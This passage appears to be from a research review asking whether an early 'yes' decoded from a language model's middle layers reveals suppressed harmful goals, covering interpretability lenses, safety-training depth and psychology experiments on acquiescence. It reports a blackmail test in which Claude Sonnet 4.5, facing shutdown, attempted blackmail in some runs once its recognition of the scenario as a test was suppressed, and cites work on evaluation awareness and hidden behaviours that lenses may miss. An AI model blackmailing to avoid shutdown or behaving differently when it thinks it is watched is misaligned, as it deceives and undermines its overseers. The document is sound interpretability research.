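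Zong and colleagues then searched for the most useful group of four MLP layers. Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches. They lie between a quarter and about two-fifths of the way through these models. The samples are small, but if the safeguard were only near the output, layers this early should not have ranked first.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, also found that the effect of tuning comes mostly from the middle layers and that early and late layers contribute little. The study used one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

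These results can be reconciled because a change to the weights at layer 10 can alter what layer 28 does. Refusal words may appear late even when training made the decisive change much earlier, so a late reversal of the margin doesn't show that late layers contain the safeguard.

Some suppression clearly happens before the last layers. In preliminary work at Anthropic published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly until the user signals a harmful purpose. The model then often gives a wrong answer, although it usually still represents the right one. They traced the failure to attention in the middle layers and ruled out a late flip from right to wrong. The model does withhold the correct answer, but that answer never gets far enough through the model for a late layer to overturn it.

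### Shallow in tokens and shallow in layers

The phrase "shallow alignment", often cited in support of the suppression view, refers to depth in the answer's tokens rather than in the model's layers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses it for models whose safety training has mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer. Such a model opens with a refusal, but its training has done little to change how it would continue an answer that opened differently.

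Token depth is a token's position in the answer, while layer depth is how far the computation of a single token has gone. Every token passes through every layer, so safety training could affect only the first few words of an answer and still change every layer. The word "shallow" makes the two easy to confuse, because researchers also call a model's early layers shallow.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) has a measure that makes the difference plain. For each token $y_t$ of an unsafe answer to a request $x$, it compares the probability before and after safety training:

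$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A positive value means that training has made the unsafe token less likely. Over tokens 20 to 100, the average was 9.0 with a staged training method and 3.3 with a standard one. The index $t$ counts tokens, and the formula uses only the model's final probabilities, not values from earlier layers. The yes-no margin $m^{(\ell)}$ instead tracks one token through the layers.

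Shallowness in tokens can also be explained without hidden preferences. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), the later words of a refusal follow so naturally from its opening that the model learns little from them. Training therefore changes the opening most. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise uses "depth" for position in the answer, and finds that harmfulness becomes easier to read from a model's internal state as a harmful answer goes on. These findings don't help explain a one-word "no", which is as shallow in tokens as an answer can be but could still depend on safety training at any layer.

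### Harmful information and harmful goals

*Who's asking?*, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, reports that harmful content can remain in a safety-trained model's earlier layers even when its answer is safe. Of the paper's findings, people cite this one most often for the suppression view. But it concerns information, and a fraud investigator knows how fraud works without favouring it.

One result in the same study suggests a default for the word "yes". In early layers, internal directions associated with answering "Yes" were similar even when their meanings differed. When the researchers kept the answer word fixed, the directions separated by meaning only in the middle layers.

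*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses goals more directly, distinguishing harmful goals and the means to achieve them from recognizing a hazard and from concepts related to safety. It compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models that had the same final safety training and refused harmful requests at similar rates. One model in each pair had learned from harmful examples before that training, and harmful goals and means were generally more accessible inside it. The difference was near zero at the first layer and largest in the middle and later layers.

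This is good evidence that safety training can leave traces of earlier training in a model, even when its refusals match those of a model without that history. The model with the harmful history also became unsafe faster when the researchers exposed both models to harmful examples again. However, the internal difference was small, averaging at most about a tenth of a concept per list of 20.

"Harmful goal" also has a narrower meaning here than in a question about what a model wants. Yang and colleagues had a language model classify each concept based only on the concept and the request. A harmful goal is one that bears on the request, and it may be the user's. For example, a model could represent phishing because it is refusing to help with it.

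A model can recognise that a request is harmful without that recognition affecting its decision. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a request was harmful and another to detect the model's decision about safety. After fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards, the decision probe did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. The paper concludes that the model no longer acted on the harm it recognised. But the model may have complied with almost every request, leaving the decision probe few refusals to learn from, so the probe's failure doesn't prove that the model had stopped representing a decision.

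Suppression need not involve an early layer. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put survey questions from the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. When a model refused a sensitive question, they looked at the scores it gave to the possible answers at the first output token. Those scores matched the views of people in the region slightly better than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 versus 0.690, where 1 is perfect agreement). The refused and answered cases may differ in other ways, and the study concerns knowledge of other people's opinions rather than endorsement. Still, the suppressed answer was readable in the final layer, alongside the refusal that replaced it. The absence of an early "yes" therefore would not show that a model has no suppressed answer.

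## The case that models accept a statement before they evaluate it

An early "yes" might also come from the way a model takes in a question. To answer "Do you want to deceive people?", the model has to represent the idea that it wants to deceive people. Perhaps the model at first affirms any proposal it represents, and later layers evaluate and reject it. If so, harmless proposals would receive an early "yes" as readily as harmful ones. The idea comes from an old dispute about whether people can understand a claim without believing it.

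### Experiments on interrupted belief

René Descartes thought that people can understand a claim without taking a position on it, and then accept or reject it. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes an extra step.

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two theories to two libraries. In Descartes's library, the librarian tags every book after reading it, red for fiction and blue for nonfiction. If a book has no tag, she can only say that she doesn't know what it is. In Spinoza's library, the librarian tags only fiction, so she will mistake an unread novel for nonfiction. The two libraries give different answers only if the librarians are interrupted before they have read everything.

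Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they were learning Hopi vocabulary. A screen showed statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which used nonsense words so that nobody could judge them from prior knowledge. The word "true" or "false" then appeared for three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded shortly afterwards, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the students tried to recall which statements were true and which were false.

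Without an interruption, students correctly identified 55% of both the true and the false statements. With an interruption, they correctly identified 58% of the true statements and 35% of the false ones. They remembered 33% of the interrupted false statements as true, up from 21% without an interruption, but they did not remember true statements as false more often.

A habit of answering "true" doesn't explain this well. It should also have raised the score on interrupted true statements by more than three points and shown up on statements the students had never seen, but they took 8% of those for false statements from the lesson and only 3% for true ones. However, each student saw just two interrupted false statements, so the fall from 55% to 35% amounts to only about 14 answers.

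In a second experiment, students watched smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was real or fake. Interruption lowered correct recall of the fake smiles from 65% to 35%, even when students knew a smile was fake before they saw it. Gilbert and colleagues inferred that people can't easily choose to start from disbelief.

A third experiment used no interruption. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then quickly read some false sentences about it without judging them. When they judged the same sentences about ten seconds later, they were right 75.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for false sentences they had not just read.

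*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) extended the work to decisions that matter. Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports in which black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Some participants also had to search for a digit among numbers on the screen. These distracted readers recommended 5.83 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look milder, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Undistracted readers recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. In another experiment, time pressure similarly increased the influence of false information on how much people liked a student.

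The role of distraction is less certain than these results suggest. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) played similar crime reports to 74 students, with one speaker reading the true statements and another the false ones. The false statements influenced judgements about as much without distraction (an effect of 0.57 standard deviations) as with it (0.48). People may therefore fail to reject a falsehood even when they have enough attention to do so. If models resembled these listeners, their final answers should still show some of the provisional acceptance.

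### Agreement as a failure to reject

Gilbert's experiments mostly test what people remember about earlier statements, whereas an early "yes" appears while a model is answering a question. In 1999, Eric Knowles and Christopher Condon applied Gilbert's theory to how people answer questions. In their two-stage account of acquiescence, people automatically accept what a yes-or-no question proposes when they understand it, then reconsider and either confirm or overturn that acceptance. Overturning it takes more effort, so distracted people agree more often. Satisficing also explains agreement by limited effort, but it doesn't require that people accept a proposal while understanding it.

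*Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence* (Hu, Suitner and Navarrete, 2024) describes how Knowles and Condon tested the account. Participants saw 50 pairs of opposite personality traits, such as "extroverted" and "introverted", and chose "It's me" or "It's not me" for each trait. A consistent person would choose each answer about half the time. Under a heavier mental load, participants chose "It's me" more often, and they were much slower to choose "It's not me".

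Hu and colleagues repeated the task with 413 Italian speakers, some of whom read the traits in English. Answering "It's not me" took longer than answering "It's me" in all three experiments, and this delay was 115 to 208 milliseconds longer in English than in Italian. In the two experiments that left out words the participants didn't know, people also chose "It's me" more often in English. *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys. Detecting Strong Attitudes and Response Effects* reports that acquiescence is stronger in fast, spontaneous survey answers.

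These timings fit the two-stage account, but people who had "It's me" ready as their usual answer would also be slower to give the other one. The buttons always carried the same words, so the task can't distinguish accepting the trait from preferring the affirmative reply.

### When people don't accept first

People had nothing to check Gilbert's nonsense statements against. Knowing that a statement was false was also uninformative, since learning that a twyrin is not a doctor reveals almost nothing about twyrins. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov argued in 2005 that people can avoid automatic acceptance when falsity is informative. For example, learning that a man does not own a phone suggests quite a lot about how he lives.

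Background knowledge also matters. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) reran the interruption experiment with real claims, some obscure ("Toothpaste contains sulfur") and others plainly false ("Soft soap is edible"). Distraction lowered accuracy on obscure false claims from 55% to 45%. Accuracy on plainly false claims fell from 83% to 79%, which was not statistically significant. That result doesn't rule out an effect, but in a second experiment using only familiar claims, accuracy was 82% with and without distraction.

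Richter and colleagues then tested whether people reject false statements without being asked to evaluate them. Participants saw three-word sentences one word at a time and judged only whether a given word was spelled correctly. They took 893 milliseconds to say "yes" to a correctly spelled last word when the sentence was false and 744 when it was true. Truth was irrelevant to the task, so people seem to have checked it automatically, and falsity slowed an unrelated "yes". This is hard to reconcile with a slow, optional rejection stage, although it doesn't exclude a very brief acceptance before the check.

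Another reply is that the lean towards "truth" depends on which answers people are allowed to give. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, showed students silent clips of speakers, each followed by the word "Truth" or "Lie", and interrupted some trials with a tone. On the interrupted trials, students who later had to choose between truth and lie leaned towards "truth", but students who could also answer "unsure" did not. Street and Kingstone conclude that people start out undecided and, if they have to guess, rely on the fact that most people tell the truth most of the time.

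Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, had participants respond from the moment a statement began, and the early lean towards "true" again disappeared when they could answer "unsure". This is evidence against a reply that a defender of Spinoza could make, that the students accepted the claims at first and became unsure by the time of the test.

This reply applies to the yes-no margin. Descartes's librarian can say she hasn't read the book yet, but a score that compares only "yes" and "no" has no option for "undecided". A positive margin is therefore as compatible with an undecided state as with provisional acceptance.

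### First answers in models

A model accepts a proposal before evaluating it only if an intermediate state represents the proposal and leans towards affirming it, and later layers reverse that lean because of what the proposal says. Some early readings don't meet the first condition, because the state at the answer position may not yet reflect the whole question, as Yoon and colleagues' work on negation showed. Such readings don't support Spinoza's claim, which is about ideas that a person has understood.

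Some evidence suggests that a single pass through a model contains a quick answer followed by a better one. In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, Hu and Franke gave models cognitive reflection tasks, puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Using the logit lens, Hu and Franke found that early layers preferred intuitive answers even when the model's final answer was correct.

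But people get the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, "10 cents", by subtracting one figure in the question from the other, so giving it doesn't involve accepting a proposed answer. Turning the puzzle into yes-or-no questions would show whether early layers only favour intuitive answers or accept any answer stated in the question. In both cases, they should lean towards "yes" on "Does the ball cost 10 cents?" On "Does the ball cost 5 cents?", they should lean towards "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second.

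In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a similar effect in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. To find a model's first guess, they made it answer each question 64 times without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right on 55.8% of letter-counting questions asked in Chinese, compared with 99.2% after reasoning. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the figures were 3.3% and 76.7%.

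The first guess kept influencing the model after it had worked out an answer. On three sets of problems, the models wrote 21% to 43% more on the half of the questions where their guesses were furthest from their final answers. These questions don't seem to have been harder, since the models took about as long to first reach an answer on them as on the other half. The models then spent longer rechecking that answer.

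Dang and colleagues also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a model reached an answer. This cut the text that normally followed by 31% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain. They conclude that rereading the question revives the first guess. Deleting the question also leaves the model with less to check its answer against, which could by itself shorten the rechecking. But in a separate experiment, training a model on wrong guesses made its overthinking worse, while training it on accurate guesses reduced it.

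This looks a little like Gilbert's false statements, which influenced people after they had learned the truth, but the two findings concern different things. Dang and colleagues' first guess is the answer the model gives after running all its layers, and the reasoning that follows takes many more passes. By that measure, if a model immediately answers "no" to "Do you want to deceive people?", its first guess is "no", even if its middle layers favoured "yes".

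### What acceptance predicts

If models accept proposals before evaluating them, the same middle layer should lean towards "yes" on both "Do you want to deceive people?" and "Do you want to be honest with people?" It should also do so on factual questions, including pairs that can't both be answered "yes", such as "Is the Nile longer than the Thames?" and "Is the Thames longer than the Nile?" A default towards the word "yes" would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers can replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, swapping their meanings half the time in case the model prefers one letter.

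| Explanation | Asked about deceiving | Asked about honesty | With neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for the word "yes" | Leans "yes" | Leans "yes" | Both leans disappear |
| Acceptance before evaluation | Leans "yes" | Leans "yes" | Both leans remain |
| Suppressed endorsement | Leans "yes" | Leans "no" | Each lean remains |

The causes can also combine. Suppose the margin at some layer is +4 on both questions and falls to +3 with neutral labels. Because the margins are equal, none of the +4 comes from a stance on deception. If the labels change nothing else, the word "yes" contributes 1 and acceptance contributes at most 3, since some of that 3 could be lens error.

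If the reversed question only adds a "not", a layer that doesn't yet reflect that word could lean towards "yes" on both versions, which wouldn't mean that the model had accepted two contradictory claims. Using opposites such as "deceive" and "be honest with" avoids this problem, provided the layer already distinguishes them.

Richter and colleagues found that people resisted false claims best when they knew the subject well, which suggests a further test. If models work the same way, acceptance should be strongest on obscure questions and weak on those with a firmly learned answer. Developers train chat models heavily to disavow deception, so a large early "yes" on whether they endorse deception and a small one on obscure facts would weaken the case for a close analogy with people.

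### A layer is not a moment under pressure

The people in these experiments sometimes lacked the time or attention to finish evaluating a claim, but a model always runs all its layers. Gilbert's tone also changed what people later remembered, whereas decoding a layer changes nothing in the model.

Weakening the late layers and letting the model answer is closer to an interruption. Deng did this, but with pairs that test a choice between two answers, so the results don't show whether a model accepts proposals. A version with yes-or-no questions could look for Gilbert's asymmetry, in which the interruption turns correct rejections into acceptances but leaves correct acceptances unchanged. It would still need neutral labels to rule out a default toward the word "yes".

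People's fast answers aren't necessarily more honest than their slow ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Under Time Pressure, People Tell Us What We Want to Hear* describes research by Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler in which people answered ten yes-or-no questions about themselves. Those who had less than 11 seconds per question gave more socially desirable answers than those who had more time. The desirable answer was "yes" to always being a good listener but "no" to sometimes feeling resentful, so time pressure did more than make people agree. If anything, the slower answers were more honest, which is a reason not to treat a model's early "yes" as its sincere answer just because it comes first.

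## Whether early layers can be read as attitudes at all

The explanations so far all depend on the layer itself leaning towards "yes". But the apparent lean could come from the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate layer's vector as though it came from the final layer. In that case there would be no attitude to explain, and perhaps not even a default. This sceptical view is persuasive for roughly the first third of a model, where none of the usual lenses is reliable. The evidence for the middle layers is mixed.

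### A fixed margin for every question

The simplest artefact takes only a little algebra. Let $\mu^{(\ell)}$ be the average of the vectors that many different yes-or-no questions produce after layer $\ell$, at the position just before the answer. The vector for a particular question $q$ is this average plus a part that depends on the question:

$$h^{(\ell)}(q) = \mu^{(\ell)} + \delta^{(\ell)}(q).$$

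The lens scores a word by multiplying the vector by that word's row of the unembedding matrix. If $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the two rows, and we leave normalisation aside, the margin is

$$m^{(\ell)}(q) = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot\mu^{(\ell)} + (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot\delta^{(\ell)}(q).$$

The first term doesn't contain $q$, so it adds the same fixed margin to every question at that layer. This margin would be exactly zero only by coincidence. In the earlier example, where the margins were +3 for deceiving people and +5 for honesty, this artefact alone could account for the +4 that the two questions share. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size, so it changes the fixed part's size from question to question but not its sign.

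The logit lens also leaves out what the later layers add on average. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the lens in effect sets the contributions of all later layers to zero. This can distort the reading if those contributions are far from zero on average, because the model may rely on their average as a constant correction. If the later layers add −6 to the margin on average, the margin on a typical question will fall from about +4 to about −2. On a question about deception, this would look like a late layer suppressing a "yes", but the same fall would happen on questions about geography.

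Belrose and colleagues measured how large such distortions can be. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's final probabilities, averaged the same way. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits, so the lens's probabilities for the words the model outputs were roughly 16 to 32 times too low. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

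They also argue that biased readings can't be a record of changing beliefs. An onlooker can't predict which way a rational reasoner's beliefs will move, because the reasoner would already have accounted for any predictable change. If a lens's readings nearly always move from "yes" to "no" between layers 40 and 60, whatever the question, the movement is a property of the lens or the layers and carries no information about the question.

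Subtracting the average margin over a varied set of questions at the same layer removes the fixed part, but it also removes any real default for "yes", which would look the same. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test how the state affects the model's output, for example by transplanting it into a neutral context and seeing whether the model then answers "yes".

### Ratios between two very unlikely words

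The yes-no margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no", so it can look decisive even when both words are very unlikely. If a layer gives "yes" a probability of one in a million and "no" one in a hundred million, "yes" is 100 times as likely and the margin is 4.6, even though nearly all of the probability belongs to other words.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the lens showed a near-zero probability for the target word through layer 21 of 28, even on prompts where the model went on to give the word a probability of about 0.94. An instruction not to use the word also made no visible difference before layer 22. Replacing early-layer activations with those from a run without the instruction had no effect on the answer, which suggests that the near-zero readings were not only a failure of the lens. Making the same replacement at layers 20 to 27 raised the word's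 probability by up to 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed.

Lederman and Mahowald found that injected thoughts multiplied the ratio of "yes" to "no" by 10 to 1,000 in middle layers, but a ratio alone doesn't show how likely either word was. The vgel.me experiment is less open to this objection because it tracked the probability of "yes" itself. Even when thousands of other words outrank both "yes" and "no", the difference between the two can still carry information that later layers use. Reporting their combined probability beside the ratio would at least show readers whether either word was likely.

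### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both the missing average and a second problem, which is that layers may store the same information in different directions. It applies a learned correction to the vector before the usual decoding:

$$\text{TunedLens}^{(\ell)}(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the directions used by layer $\ell$ into those used by the last layer. Training leaves the model unchanged. It starts with no correction and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer, so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible on ordinary text. The resulting lens was much less biased than the logit lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible predictions at layers before 21, where the logit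 lens gave none.

However, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, it learns to use any early clue that helps, whether or not the model has worked out the answer yet. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. On one prompt that required several steps, other lenses showed "Mars" and then the answer, "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. When the model's final answer is "no", the tuned lens could likewise give "no" at a layer that still favoured "yes", hiding the early "yes" signal.

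In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens, but the whole advantage came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. So we would learn little about the question from a tuned-lens "yes" at those layers.

Deng found that the training text matters too. A tuned lens trained on text like the test items shrank the middle-layer lean towards wrong answers, while one trained on general text restored it. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned to remove the lean he was measuring. For questions about harmful goals, this is a reason not to train the lens on a chat model's denials. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on the base model LLaMA worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chat model derived from it, so a researcher could train the lens before chat training and apply it afterwards. The lens would then learn its correction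 for "yes" and "no" from ordinary text, where few sentences are answers to questions, so the correction could still be wrong for yes-or-no questions.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, replaced the trained correction with one that they calculate from the model's own responses to small changes. Take the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and nudge it slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final vector moves for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The researchers averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

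$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; t \le t'}{\mathrm{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The lens then applies this average before decoding:

$$\text{lens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h^{(\ell)})\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The effect of a nudge along a direction depends on the passage, so averaging over many contexts is needed to keep only what that direction tends to make the model output.

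Barez and colleagues explain that this lens measures influence on the model's outputs, whereas the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next word. A high score for "yes" therefore means that the state tends to promote "yes" now or soon, which isn't quite the same as favouring "yes" as the answer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of what the lens picks up relates to the next few words, along with some important concepts.

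The Jacobian lens also keeps the fixed margin. Its formula has no term like $b_\ell$, so the average vector adds $(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot J_\ell\,\mu^{(\ell)}$ to the margin on every question. A better lens of this kind can change the size or even the sign of the shared "yes", but researchers still have to subtract it.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings made sense from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Later readings simply matched the next word. Earlier readings were mostly noise, and any two of the three lenses agreed on the top word at most occasionally. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain something the lens fails to read.

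One experiment, which didn't use a lens, suggests that something in the model changes at about that depth. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it sat close to one or the other.

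If the same percentages held in a 64-layer model, the usable range would run from about layer 24 to layer 59. The "yes" in the vgel.me experiment began to rise around layer 52, where the logit lens and the Jacobian lens should largely agree. The best-documented signals therefore fall within the usable range, but a "yes" at layer 15 would come from a depth where the lenses fail. But the range comes from a different model, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the boundaries are less sharp in some models.

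### How the Jacobian lens has fared

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known intermediate word, such as "Mars", that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found these words more reliably than the other two lenses on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets. Swapping one intermediate word for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the model's answer more often, which is evidence that the model uses those directions.

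Outside researchers have reproduced several of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but the Jacobian lens did poorly in an independent test on GPT-2. It recovered the model's next word less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, and more data and different settings did not fix this. Predicting the next word is not the lens's purpose, and Gurnee and colleagues had also found it the worst of the three at that task, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. However, the lens also did worse on words up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose. GPT-2 is a small model on which the logit lens works unusually well, so these results may not carry over to large chat models. They are still a reason to check the lens on each model before relying on it.

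Other comparisons found modest gains for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which Minerva-7B ranked the correct word among its top ten internally but did not output it. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. In the four extra cases, the correct word ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens, so the difference depended on the top-ten cut-off.

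Which words are counted can matter more than which lens is used. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to predict when a model would output a marker linked to recognising that it was being tested. With Anthropic's word list, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An extended list raised it to 0.717 with the same lens, although one benchmark stayed near chance. Anyone reading "yes" and "no" also has to choose which spellings and synonyms to count.

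*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) used the lens to decode differences between the weights of a normal model and versions with hidden behaviours. The lens often ranked the revealing word higher within a layer, but it also raised the same unrelated words at many layers, so a "yes" that persists over 20 layers shouldn't be treated as 20 separate pieces of evidence. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations and gives the noisier groups less weight. It improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings tested.

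### Decoded words are not yet attitudes

Even an accurate lens gives a ranked list of words without the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with "spider", "legs" and "eight", which readers can easily combine into the fact that spiders have eight legs. "Want", "deceive" and "yes" are harder to interpret because they could come from a model that wants to deceive, one that has recognised a question about deceiving, or one preparing to deny that it wants to deceive.

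A blackmail test shows how hard these signals can be to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before it had written anything, "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" ranked high in the lens, yet it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicate that the model has recognised an artificial scenario, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

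So the model did have some propensity to blackmail that didn't show in its normal behaviour. The decoded words alone could not have established this, because a model can recognise something without endorsing it. It's also unclear how the intervention worked. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, so the intervention may have acted through the model's written reasoning rather than through a silent judgement.

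Single words are poor measures of an attitude, and contrasts between groups of words may do better. Braun, Loose and colleagues' *U-Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to find directions for many words expressing doubt and many expressing certainty, then subtracts the average of one group from that of the other, which suppresses what the groups have in common. Pushing a model along the resulting directions made it hesitate even on simple questions, so they affect behaviour. A contrast between words of approval and disapproval might measure an attitude to deception better than "yes" and "no" do, but it would need the same kind of test, and it would still have a fixed part to subtract.

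### Errors that differ between questions

Deng's results show that the lens may make different errors on a question and its reversed version, which would limit how much reversing the question helps. His difference in differences cancels any fixed preference for one word, yet for Llama the raw logit lens still gave a middle-layer lean of 0.72 towards the wrong answer, while the causal measure, based on transplanted states, gave 0.023. The lens output reflected a difference between the contexts that the model hardly used.

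This can reverse a comparison between models. On the items Deng used for his training experiments, the raw lens gave the untrained Llama-3-8B a larger lean than the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.716 against 0.487. The causal measure reversed the order, with 0.049 for Llama and 0.129 for Qwen. A transplant is also an imperfect standard, because the neutral context may change how later layers treat the state. But unlike a lens reading alone, it tests whether the model can act on what the lens detects.

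Results with neutral labels are also hard to interpret, because models may connect an answer to its label only late in the computation. When Deng compared whole answer phrases instead of the labels A and B, the lean in the middle layers was about five times as large. If a "yes" disappears at layer 30 when A and B replace the words, the lean may have been only towards the word "yes", or the model may not yet have connected A to its answer by that layer.

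### Preferences that a lens can miss

None of this shows that early layers lack information about preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, provide evidence that they can hold it. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of product. For example, a character choosing a washing machine might care a lot about noise and little about price. Each option had five attributes, and the character's preferred option was the one with the higher weighted total:

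$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\tilde{x}_i,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the value of attribute $i$ on a common scale and $p_i$ is the weight that the character gives it. The weights were random, and the training examples showed only the choices.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state the weights. They judged a model's faithfulness by how well its stated weights correlated with the weights its choices implied. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its faithfulness was about 0.25. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report its weights.

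When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version reacted 5 to 6 layers earlier than the first. They suspected that accurate reports depend on storing preferences early enough for the model's existing machinery for describing things to use them. To test this, they retrained the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, allowing changes in only some of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave markedly more faithful reports than training all 40. Training only later layers never produced this improvement. Faithfulness was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with the first 5 to 15 frozen. The benefit therefore came from where the training took place, not just from changing fewer layers.

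The version with changes only in the first 10 layers is the most informative. Those layers lie in the first quarter of the model, where a lens would probably return noise, yet changing them was enough to guide both the model's choices and its reports. Lenses that decode into words may also miss a lot in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the active word directions in their lens account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass those directions.

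The experiment undermines the inference that a model has no preferences because a lens shows nothing or gives meaningless output, but it doesn't show that an early "yes" reflects a preference. The researchers forced the preferences into early layers, and the preferences belonged to fictional characters. Changing weights in layer 10 also needn't produce anything resembling a "yes" at layer 10, since later layers may turn that layer's output into an answer. Atkinson and colleagues could tell which reports were accurate only because they could compare them with the models' choices, and that comparison isn't possible for a goal that a model has had no occasion to act on.

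## How surveys separate agreement with the content from a habit of agreeing

Survey researchers separate attitudes from acquiescence, the habit of agreeing regardless of content, by wording half their questions so that "yes" expresses the attitude and the other half so that "no" does. They call this balanced keying. Psychologists learned its value during a long dispute over a questionnaire about fascism.

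### The F scale

Theodor Adorno and colleagues published the F scale in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) to measure how receptive people were to fascist ideas. Respondents read statements about topics like authority, toughness and superstition. Agreeing always counted as authoritarian, so someone who tended to agree with any sweeping statement would score as a potential fascist.

Adorno and colleagues knew of this danger. According to Jordan (1977), in *The Use of Covariance Structure Analysis for the Exploration of Acquiescence*, they wrote items keyed the other way but dropped them because they correlated poorly with the total score. Acquiescence could have caused those poor correlations. It makes answers to items with the same key more similar, so the few items with the opposite key look faulty. Selecting items by their correlation with the total can then make the bias worse.

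The F scale correlated with measures of traits including ethnocentrism, rigidity, dogmatism and suggestibility. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes* warned that wording might explain these correlations better than the items' content.

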